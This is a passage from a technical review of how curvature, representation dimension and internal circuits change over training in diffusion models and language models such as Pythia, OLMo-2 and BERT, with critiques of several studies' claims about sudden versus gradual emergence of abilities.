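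*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (October 2026) found that curvature around the training images rose along with memorisation in diffusion models, whereas it fell in the classifiers. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they train on a squared error, which has no probability that can approach 1. The result therefore fits the view that confidence caused the decline in the classifiers, although the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

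The rise alone could not show when memorisation began, because it started while the share of copied images was still flat. In the experiments on faces, a better sign was the point at which curvature around validation images separated from curvature around training images. With 10,240 training images, this happened after about 100,000 steps, when the model began to copy. Validation loss did not reveal memorisation in the ImageNet experiments, because it kept falling while the models memorised. The curvature around an individual face also did not predict how often the model would reproduce that face.

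### Controls for a claim about abstraction

The most informative experiment would vary the learning rate and the data independently. One could train the large TRACE model on its original corpus and on a corpus with scrambled sentences, at two constant learning rates, with five random seeds per combination. These 20 runs would take less than two days on one graphics card.

The three explanations predict different results. If step size drives the fall, changing the learning rate should change the level of curvature or the timing of its fall on both corpora. If confidence drives it, curvature should also fall on the scrambled corpus once the model has memorised it. If the fall reflects abstraction, it should be much larger on the original corpus than on the scrambled one at the same confidence, and its timing should track results on an independent test of abstraction even when the learning rate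 changes. A small model may not be able to memorise all the scrambled sentences, and the comparison would then need a smaller corpus.

The measurements need some care as well:

- The study should report the optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule, and plot the stability limit beside the matching form of sharpness. For Adam, this means the preconditioned Hessian.
- Every checkpoint should use the same large sample of training examples, with a separate curve for held-out examples. A new small batch each time would add noise and bias the extreme eigenvalues.
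- Curvature should appear both as measured and at constant confidence, preferably with a measure that rescaling the neurons cannot change.
- The independent test should use combinations that the network has not seen, and the study should date its result separately in each run.

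## Language models observed across checkpoints

Researchers would have to train many copies of a network under different conditions to separate the rival explanations of a curvature collapse. Few groups can afford that with models of several billion weights, so most evidence at this scale comes from checkpoints that developers have published. Most of these checkpoints belong to two families of models, Pythia and OLMo-2. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, all on the same text in the same order. The non-profit institute AI2 trained the OLMo-2 models on over ten times as much text.

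Researchers have measured dimension in these checkpoints far more often than curvature, so their results mainly concern the rise and levelling off of dimension, which is half of the pattern that Aljaafari and colleagues proposed.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 passages of web text through successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion weights) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). For each passage, they took the last layer's representation of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. They computed the covariance matrix of these representations and summarised its eigenvalues in two ways.

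RankMe is the effective rank of the covariance matrix, and αReQ is the exponent α in a power law fitted to that matrix's eigenvalues, λᵢ ∝ i⁻ᵅ. If α is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a hundredth. A high αReQ therefore means that a few directions hold most of the variance, so RankMe is usually low.

Training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe changed direction twice. It dropped rapidly during learning-rate warm-up. At step 1,000, still in warm-up, OLMo-2 7B answered prompts with loops of repeated words. RankMe then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. It fell again in the compression-seeking phase that followed, as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The sequence appeared in both model families and in intermediate layers, and it persisted when the researchers changed the number,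 length or source of the passages.

To measure memorisation, they compared each Pythia model with an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. The score was the rank correlation between the probabilities the two models gave to answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. It rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or dipped slightly. In 89% of cases the matching run was at most five tokens long, so the score mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. This memorisation differs from the kind seen in grokking, because common phrases also occur in unseen text and learning them helps a model predict it.

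Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the ∞-gram score levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to better use of long-range context. But answering trivia questions without a source text also requires recalling facts from the training data, so the gain is poor evidence of a move away from memorisation.

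They also correlated SciQ accuracy with both measures across checkpoints:

| Model | RankMe | αReQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.759 | 0.810 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.713 | 0.668 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.635 | 0.694 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.885 | 0.837 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.839 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-2 1B | −0.616 | 0.540 |

All the p-values are below 0.003, but they were calculated as if the checkpoints were independent, when the checkpoints are successive states of one training run. For Pythia, the p-values correspond to only about 20 checkpoints per model. The sign of the correlation also depends on which checkpoints the researchers include. SciQ accuracy rises both while RankMe grows and while it shrinks, so a sample drawn mostly from the compression phase will give a negative correlation.

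A further experiment makes it less likely that compression itself improved performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia 1B's representations, SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, about what guessing among four answers would give. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 84.9%, so the ten were almost unnecessary for this task.

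#### Phases without anything to abstract

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear classifier, but only when some classes were more common than others and the representations had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of the network. The classifier first separated the common classes, then expanded its representations as its predictions for those classes became more confident. When it began to separate the rare classes, it had no spare dimensions and reused the dominant ones, so effective rank fell. When either condition was missing, the representations expanded and then levelled off.

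Their analysis assumes that the inputs are perpendicular, so learning about one input doesn't help in predicting another and there is no general rule to find. If the same three phases can arise without a general rule to learn, their appearance in a language model is not evidence of abstraction.

The mathematical explanation is less complete than the simulation. Li and colleagues prove that each singular value σᵢ of the representations grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, dσᵢ/dt = gᵢσᵢ, but compression also requires gᵢ to be larger for the dominant directions. If two singular values of 2 and 1 both double, for example, their shares of the variance stay the same, and so does RankMe.

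#### How sharp the boundaries are

The first boundary roughly follows the learning-rate warm-up, which the developers chose. The second is the peak of the RankMe curve. A smooth curve is level at its peak, so dimension is changing most slowly at the supposed switch from expansion to compression. Li and colleagues identify the phases by the direction of the curves and offer no statistical test for a sharp transition. Each published model comes from a single training run, so their error bars show variation between samples of text, not between runs.

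The sequence is not always one-way. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and compression late in pretraining. In an 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences raised RankMe, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered it. The drop accompanied a narrower range of solutions. After the reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on competition mathematics with 16 attempts at each problem, but worse with 256.

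Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. The three-phase description usefully summarises how one measure changes in these models, but it is weak evidence for an abrupt shift to abstraction.

### Does geometry change before ability?

A change in representations that reliably preceded a new ability could serve as a warning. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for such a change in six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each was trained on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition, multiplication and finding remainders, at three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations of task, level and model size.

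In the smallest model, Billa compared five measures on the eight combinations of hard task and level that it acquired:

| Measure | Changed before acquisition | Quality of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | Clear fall and recovery |
| Sharpness for each task | 8 of 8 | Large swings between checkpoints |
| Rank of gradient covariance | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Effective rank of gradients | 3 of 8 | Usually too late |
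| LLC | No distinct event | Early peak, then a steady decline |

The sharpness result matters most for claims about curvature. On the remainder task, sharpness ranged from 200 to 1,600 within the first 2,000 steps, so a single drop would have given a researcher little reason to expect a new ability.

RankMe is a much cleaner measure, but its perfect record of falling before hard tasks are learned follows largely from how Billa defines those tasks. It fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps in every task and model size, and hard tasks are those that generally take thousands of steps to learn, so the fall was almost certain to come first. It also occurred in the smallest model, which never learned the hardest level of multiplication. Billa acknowledges that RankMe separates easy tasks from hard ones but does not predict the order in which tasks are learned within either group.

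RankMe came first in all cases at the middle level of difficulty, but that perfect record depends on which levels are included. Another of Billa's tables gives 89% for the two models with 25 and 85 million weights, which is probably eight cases out of nine. The exception is probably one-digit multiplication, which these models learned within 900 steps.

On the remainder task, RankMe fell to about 2 in models of every size. Billa suggests that this is the smallest dimension the task needs, because remainders fit on a circle. But most models reached this value long before they could do the task, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles, which together need ten dimensions. A simpler possible explanation is that models learn early in training to give nearly the same response to every question of one type.

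Billa also trained probes to predict the correct output token from the last layer. Just before the smallest model acquired two-digit addition, the probe got 75% of tokens right, while the model got 43% of complete answers right. Billa interprets such gaps as hidden learning, but notes that the two scores measure different things. The difference in scoring could account for this whole gap, because if each digit is independently right 75% of the time, a three-digit answer is completely right 42% of the time.

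To test for a cause, Billa froze one layer of the smallest model during the collapse. With one random seed, the model learned the hardest addition task 14,000 steps later when the output layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the input layer was frozen. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed learning. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

#### The lead in Pythia

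Billa then examined Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. On prompts from seven benchmarks, RankMe fell by 50% to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered. It did not predict improvement on any of the seven. Billa attributes this to the benchmarks being too easy for the larger models.

After screening seven more benchmarks, Billa found one that the largest model learned late, a logic task about putting objects in order. The model's accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that RankMe led accuracy by about 49,000 steps, apparently counting from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24% accuracy.

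A minimum at step 32 is very unlikely to be specific to logical deduction. The 410-million-weight model had a similar minimum at the same step, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, while the other model went on to succeed.

In the first version of *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (2026), Billa wrote that early signals for individual tasks did not carry over to Pythia, and that Hessian measures lagged behind new abilities. The revised version says that early signals do carry over, based on one task, and that sharpness does not lag when measured separately on each task. On the evidence from Pythia, the first version was more accurate about RankMe.

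### Stages in the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided training into stages based on changes in the LLC, which falls when more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unaffected. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights that had to infer a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. This use of information from earlier in a prompt is called in-context learning.

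They smoothed each LLC curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step and placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or came close to it. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage:

| Model and stage | Steps | LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common phrases and uses word position |
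| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Makes the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Becomes less reliable on unusually large inputs |
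| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | Reliability declines further as more weights shrink to zero |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. Each model also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

The language model learned pairs of tokens, then longer phrases, and only later a procedure that works for any repeated sequence. This procedure is closer to abstraction than anything the RankMe studies test, but it took thousands of training steps to learn, and the LLC rose as the induction heads formed. In the regression model, the LLC fell substantially while the model became worse on unusual inputs. A network can therefore become simpler without finding a more general rule.

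Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five seeds and found the same stages, although the last stage split into two in three of the language model runs. They acknowledge that the stage boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice of a logarithmic scale and the threshold for a near-zero slope. Since they searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, a comparison with arbitrary boundaries would show how much better than chance the LLC is at locating changes. They use the word "drives" in their title but leave a causal link to future work.

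Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian. In the regression model, the Hessian trace and largest eigenvalues did not reveal three of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together at first, but at about step 20,000 curvature began to fall while the LLC kept rising. This was halfway through the stage in which the model learned to use its examples, so dating the model's development by the first fall in curvature would have picked a point where they found no boundary. Near step 120,000, curvature began to rise again while the LLC was still falling.

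### Word combinations and the shape of representations

The studies so far compare geometry with test scores or internal mechanisms. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) also controlled the structure of the input in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They generated 17-word English sentences with 12 variable positions, each filled from its own list of 50 words. In one dataset, every position varied independently. In others, neighbouring positions varied together in groups of two, three or four, which reduced the independent choices from 12 to as few as three without changing how often each word appeared. They also made a shuffled copy of every dataset.

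Lee and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, and linear dimension as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. In fully trained Pythia models, intrinsic dimension was in the tens at every model size, while linear dimension grew in proportion to model width and reached the thousands. Shuffling the words lowered intrinsic dimension but raised linear dimension. They conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects surface variety.

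In Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000 and then shifted between layers. Scores on language and reasoning tests began to rise at about the same time. Lee and colleagues call this a phase transition. The fall also occurred when sentences were shuffled and when dimension was measured linearly, so it is not specific to grammar or meaning. Pythia's learning rate warms up over the first 1% of training, or about 1,430 steps, which may also have contributed.

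Comparing the datasets gives a better result. Early in training, sentences with more independent choices had a higher intrinsic dimension whether or not the words were in order. From about step 1,000, this difference almost disappeared for shuffled sentences, but for ordinary sentences it settled at about 25. The models' representations had evidently become sensitive to word order in a way that preserved the independent choices. The TRACE experiments lacked this kind of control. The comparison still leaves some doubt about the role of meaning, because shuffled sentences are also unlike the models' usual input, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliarity prevents the models from combining the words.

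### Phases across layers

Some papers use "phase" to mean a range of layers in a finished model rather than a period of training. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of text representations across the layers of five 32-layer models. In four of them, intrinsic dimension began to rise around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly come back down by layer 20. In the fifth, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was much smaller for shuffled text and absent in untrained models. Cheng and colleagues also report that an earlier onset, meaning onset at an earlier layer, goes with better language modelling.

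This is reasonable evidence that trained models build abstract representations in their middle layers, but it cannot show whether they acquired that ability suddenly. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes three phases across layers in eight models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Effective rank rises in the first phase, stabilises in the second and stays roughly constant in the third. These layer phases are unrelated to the three phases of pretraining.

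In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) connect the two kinds of phase. For each layer, they plot how distinct a document's average representation is from those of other documents, and how many directions its tokens spread over. The points for successive layers entered a small central region and stayed there in eight trained models, but drifted away in most of 156 networks with random weights. Song and colleagues treat the training step as a control parameter and interpret the training of Pythia 1.4B as a transition between these behaviours. They expect the zone where the two groups overlap to narrow in deeper networks. Confirming this would be a step towards showing a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

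### An earlier dispute about compression

In 2017, before these models existed, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that deep networks in general first fit their data and then compress it. They based this on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to discard as much of an input as possible while keeping what predicts the answer. They estimated the mutual information between each layer and the input, and found a short period of fitting followed by a long one in which the layers lost information about the input. They suggested that this compression explained why networks generalise.

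In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression depended on the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, and the original researchers had estimated information by sorting each neuron's output into bins. Inputs of 2.5 and 3.5 give tanh outputs of about 0.987 and 0.998, which would share a bin 0.05 wide, so the difference disappears from the estimate. A ReLU leaves both inputs unchanged, so they stay far apart. As weights grew during training, more tanh neurons reached their flat ends and the estimated information fell. Networks with ReLUs generally showed no compression, yet they could generalise well. Saxe and colleagues found no causal connection between compression and generalisation.

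In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose early in training and later fell in four Bloom models, Pythia 2.8B and TinyLlama. They describe this as unfolding information and then refining it into compact concepts, and they link it to the 2017 proposal. The rise and fall did not follow the warm-up schedule, which rules out the schedule as a simple explanation. But intrinsic dimension is not mutual information, and the earlier dispute is a good reason to check whether a compression phase also appears with other measures and architectures before treating it as a cause of generalisation.

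### Limits of the checkpoint evidence

Published checkpoints are often too far apart to show whether a change was abrupt. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps. A change that appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000 could have taken ten steps or the whole interval. Billa's collapse is easier to date because it came early, when the checkpoints were closer together, but a study that started at step 1,000 would miss it.

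Agreement between Pythia models of different sizes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the models share an architecture and a training recipe and see the same text in the same order. Any effect of these will recur at every size. OLMo-2 is a useful second case, but two recipes are still very few.

The measures of dimension differ even in the direction of change. *NITP* (2026) reports that under ordinary next-token training, effective rank collapses quickly and stays low. It calculated this rank from all the tokens in a batch, whereas Li and colleagues used only the last token of each passage.

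| Study | Measure | Course over training |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank, last layer | Falls, rises, falls |
| *NITP* | Effective rank, last layer | Falls and stays low |
| Lee and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, each layer | Falls sharply, then shifts between layers |
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, each layer | Rises |
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension, average of layers | Rises, then falls |

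Some of these conflicts may come from differences in texts, layers and checkpoints, and others from real differences between the quantities. *IdEst* (2026) associates high-quality representations with low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank, which can occur together when the representations lie on a curved surface. Li and colleagues calculate RankMe from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, while Billa uses singular values, which give higher numbers for the same data.

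Direct measurements of the Hessian are much rarer. Kalra and colleagues explain that the fast attention software used in large models often cannot compute second derivatives, so most studies of sharpness have used models with about 10 million weights. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* calls the calculation infeasible for models with billions of weights, although Ramasinghe and colleagues have since tracked sharpness at that scale. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes estimates of the Hessian trace taken every 4,000 steps of pretraining. A curvature collapse as quick as the one in the large TRACE model could fall between two of these measurements. Billa computed sharpness on general text for the two smaller Pythia models and found no signal before new abilities appeared.

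OLMo-2 7B is the best model for comparing curvature and dimension, because researchers have measured both in its checkpoints. Critical sharpness fell early and then rose for the rest of pretraining, including the later phases of expansion and compression measured by RankMe. By this measure, curvature was rising when Aljaafari and colleagues' account suggests it should have been low. The Hessian trace could still have fallen, and estimating it at a few dozen of the public checkpoints would show whether it did.

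## Sudden or gradual: tracking circuits and choosing metrics

Curvature and dimension describe a whole network. A more direct way to date when an abstraction appears is to find the components responsible for it and track them through training. Aljaafari and colleagues did this for semantic roles in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (July 2026, in the Findings of the ACL, a language-processing conference), and concluded that the mechanisms form by gradual refinement, not in phase transitions. Researchers who tracked other mechanisms have reported sudden changes. Some of this disagreement comes from metrics, which can make a smooth change look sudden or hide a sudden one.

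### Circuits and edge attribution

A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. The connection, or edge, from component u to component v is therefore the part of v's input that came from u.

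To test an edge, researchers can run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, then repeat the first run with that edge carrying its value from the second. If the prediction changes, the edge matters. Doing this for every edge at every checkpoint would take too long, so edge attribution estimates all the effects from a few gradients. The score of an edge is

S = Δᵤ · gᵥ,

where Δᵤ is the difference in u's output between the two prompts and gᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input.

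A single gradient can give a poor estimate of an effect if the response has levelled off. Suppose the loss is min(x, 1) for an input x, and changing the prompt moves x from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Aljaafari and colleagues average the gradient over five points between the prompts. In this example, the gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.4, so the estimate is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

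Because the scores are only estimates, they also ran the network with nothing but the circuit active. If M(C) is its accuracy in that state, M(E) its accuracy with every edge active and M(∅) its accuracy with none, then

faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(E) − M(∅)).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network.

### Semantic-role circuits in Pythia

The prompts in this study stop just before a noun. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the next word should be a goal, such as "office". If the sentence ends in "with the" instead, the next word should be an instrument, such as "truck". Aljaafari and colleagues studied eight roles (beneficiary, instrument, location, time, goal, path, source and topic) in Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, and used LLaMA-1B for comparison. At each checkpoint, they kept the 200 highest-scoring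 edges as the circuit.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that 89–92% of the attribution lies within 28 components. This overstates the concentration, because they calculate the share within a circuit they had already selected. If a circuit had 28 components of equal importance, the top 20 would hold 71% of its attribution. The smallest Pythia model has only 24 attention heads and 6 feed-forward blocks, and its circuits need 15 to 18 components, about half the network, to reach 95%. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) describes a different test, removing whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. In GPT-2 Medium, it took about 21 of the 48 layers to account for 80% of the total effect on recognising agents.

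#### The evidence for gradual change

To look for a transition, Aljaafari and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the top 20 components' share of attribution over training and estimated where the slope changed. In Pythia 1B, the 95% confidence interval for this change point in the time role ran from step 128 to step 114,000. They argue that such wide intervals rule out a discrete transition.

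A wide interval shows only that the method could not locate a single break. Gradual change would produce a wide interval, but so would a noisy curve or several sudden changes. The procedure may also be unstable, since its best estimate for the instrument role, step 50,000, lies outside its interval of steps 128 to 10,000.

The top-20 share is also a coarse measure of reorganisation. In diagrams of the strongest edges, the time circuit had 16 components and no attention heads at step 71,000, but 22 components, including seven heads, by the end of training at step 143,000. The way the network handles the role changed substantially, even if the share of attribution held by the top 20 components changed smoothly.

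Faithfulness changed much more erratically. For the path role, it spiked at step 71,000 and then collapsed. For the instrument role, it was about 2.45 at step 0, before the network had learned anything. Such values probably reflect a tiny denominator. If accuracy were 1% with no edges active, 2% with all of them and 3.45% with only the circuit, faithfulness would be 2.45, although the network could hardly do the task. Later swings are harder to explain this way. The published change-point estimates are for the attribution share, not faithfulness, so they cannot rule out sudden changes in what the circuits do.

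#### When the circuits emerge

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that circuits settle structurally well before the network depends on them. Their own figures for Pythia 1B mostly show the opposite:

| Role | Main components settle at step | Indispensable from step |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 128 | 512 |
| Location | 128 | 128 |
| Instrument | 128 | 32 |
| Path | 1,000 | 64 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Topic | 5,000 | 512 |
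| Source | 5,000 | 512 |

Only the time circuit settled before it became indispensable, and the beneficiary circuit never met the criterion for indispensability. The conclusion fits the 14-million-weight model better, where the main components for goal, location and time settled by step 512 and the circuits became indispensable later, at steps 5,000, 1,000 and 71,000 respectively.

Neither column is very reliable. The goal circuit cannot be indispensable at step 0, because an untrained network has no ability that removing the circuit could take away. Under one of the paper's definitions, a circuit is indispensable if the network performs worse with only that circuit active than with everything active. A useless circuit would also pass this test.

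The test for settling is lenient. It requires an overlap of 0.6 between the top 20 components at successive checkpoints, where overlap is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either list, so 15 shared components are enough. Pythia 1B has 16 feed-forward blocks, most of which appear in every role's diagram, so the blocks could nearly satisfy the test even if every attention head on the list changed.

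#### Are the circuits abstract?

The best evidence for abstraction comes from a test in which Aljaafari and colleagues reworded the prompts, for example by changing "in the" to "near the" or "with the" to "using the". In the finished 1-billion-weight model, the location circuit's faithfulness fell by only 0.05 and the instrument circuit's rose by 0.02. This test is more convincing than the probes in the TRACE experiments, although it doesn't show when the abstraction formed.

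The prompts still leave a simpler explanation open. Within each pair, only the preposition phrase changes, so a network could succeed by learning that places often follow "near the" and tools often follow "using the", without connecting the noun to the verb. Prompts that use the same preposition for different roles would help test this, such as "with" before a tool in one sentence and before a companion in another.

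The comparison between models is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism. Pythia 1B and LLaMA-1B had 51% of their top components in common, more than any two Pythia models, but only 14% of their edges. Both have 16 layers, and Aljaafari and colleagues match components by position. Two circuits of 22 components that shared all 16 feed-forward blocks and no attention heads would overlap by 16/28, or 57%. A match between head 2 in one model and head 2 in another means little, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

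### Does this contradict the TRACE result?

TRACE tracked curvature and dimension in small models trained on artificial sentences, while the circuit study tracked attribution and accuracy in models trained on natural text. Curvature could therefore have collapsed in Pythia while its circuits changed slowly.

That possibility would not support the broader claim, however. If curvature fell quickly while the circuits for semantic roles kept developing for most of training, the fall would not mark when the network acquired those roles. The circuit study therefore gives reason to doubt that a fall in curvature is a universal signature of abstraction, but it does not show that the original curves were wrong.

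The large TRACE model has only 12 attention heads and three feed-forward blocks, so researchers could test every edge directly instead of relying on gradient estimates. They could do this at closely spaced checkpoints around the reported transition. If the role circuits formed when the curvature fell, in each run and at more than one learning rate, the original claim would be considerably stronger.

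### Parts that form quickly and join slowly

Sudden and gradual changes can occur in the same circuit. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to German text. Neurons in later layers recognise common German three-token sequences and predict how they continue, and in the fully trained model they rely on the German neuron to do so.

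The network learned both the German neuron and the sequences around the tenth checkpoint. At first the two worked separately, and removing the neuron barely affected the predictions. The predictions then depended more and more on the neuron as training continued, until removing it more than doubled the loss on those sequences. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, because it joins parts that already exist.

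The model's predictions of the sequences hardly improved as the parts joined, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the process. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference by stopping the sequence neurons from responding to other languages. They chose sequences that depend strongly on the German neuron, so the result may not be typical. They also suggest that learning-rate warm-up may partly explain the early jump, which coincided with rapid improvement on English and German text in general.

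Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a similar contrast in how Pythia models make verbs agree with subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They tested ten training runs of the 410-million-weight model. Up to step 512, every run got less than 2% of sentence pairs right, but median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end.

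The mechanism kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. In Pythia 1B, two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early in training, but a third head did so later. The number of neurons needed for at least half the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. The final circuit was much sparser than the early one, and Yao and colleagues could reduce its main channel to 18 neurons and one head. They note that Tigges and colleagues had also found that a circuit's components can change while its algorithm stays the same.

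### Mechanisms that appear suddenly

The formation of induction heads is the best-known example of an abrupt change in a language model. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 as a mechanism for learning from a prompt. The circuit needs a head in one layer that copies information about each token to the next token, and a head in a later layer that uses this information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

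A circuit like this may form abruptly because neither part is much use without the other. Suppose the parts have strengths a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The gradient for each strength is about 0.01 in size when both strengths are 0.01, and 0.375 when both are 0.5. Learning starts slowly and speeds up, which produces a plateau followed by a steep drop, even though the equations are smooth. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a related explanation for plateaus in networks that predict a token from several preceding ones. Solutions that use fewer preceding tokens are nearly stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes, so training slows there.

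How sudden the change looks also depends on the time scale. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, induction heads formed during a stage that lasted 8,500 steps.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a sharper sequence in BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. During a brief window in training, some of its attention heads learned to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, scores on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, began to rise quickly. The accompanying drop in loss lasted 20,000 to 30,000 of the 300,000 training steps studied. The same order appeared in all three training runs.

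They then changed the loss to reward or penalise attention between grammatically related words. The table gives results after 100,000 steps:

| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The lasting penalty removed the sudden improvement in grammar, which is better causal evidence than timing alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the penalised networks still scored 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these networks eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Penalising attention between unrelated words at similar distances would show how much of the drop in score came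 from restricting attention in general.

The geometry differs from the TRACE pattern. Intrinsic dimension declined for most of training, including a steep fall just before the attention structure appeared. It rose abruptly only between the appearance of that structure and the improvement in grammar, an interval that Chen and colleagues call a memorisation phase. The grammatical structure therefore came before the supposed memorisation.

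### How a metric can create a jump

Some sudden improvements come from scoring. Suppose that a network must produce ten tokens and that each is independently right with probability p. The chance of an exact match is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match over ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

If per-token accuracy rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.95, exact match rises from about 0.11 to 0.60. A researcher who saw only exact match might infer that the network had suddenly learned the task. Chen and colleagues attribute this objection to Schaeffer and colleagues, who found in 2023 that many abrupt gains in ability came from thresholded metrics such as accuracy.

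The agreement test used by Yao and colleagues has a similar threshold, because a network must choose the right verb for both the singular and the plural sentence to score. Early in training, the models always rated the singular verb as more likely, so they got half of the individual sentences right but scored zero on pairs. By step 2,000 the right verb was typically about 28 times as likely as the wrong one, so the models did change, but the pair score exaggerates how abruptly.

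The objection does not explain every jump. A continuous, steadily increasing formula such as p¹⁰ can steepen a smooth curve but cannot create a true discontinuity. Chen and colleagues still found their transitions when they used continuous metrics, and also when they plotted them against the size of the weights instead of training steps. Their rule dates a transition to the point where a curve's slope increases most. Almost any curve has such a point, so the rule cannot establish that a sudden change occurred.

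*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that models learn some tasks gradually during training, even though performance on those tasks jumps as model size increases. A jump in performance across model sizes is therefore not evidence of a sudden change within a training run.

### How an average can hide one

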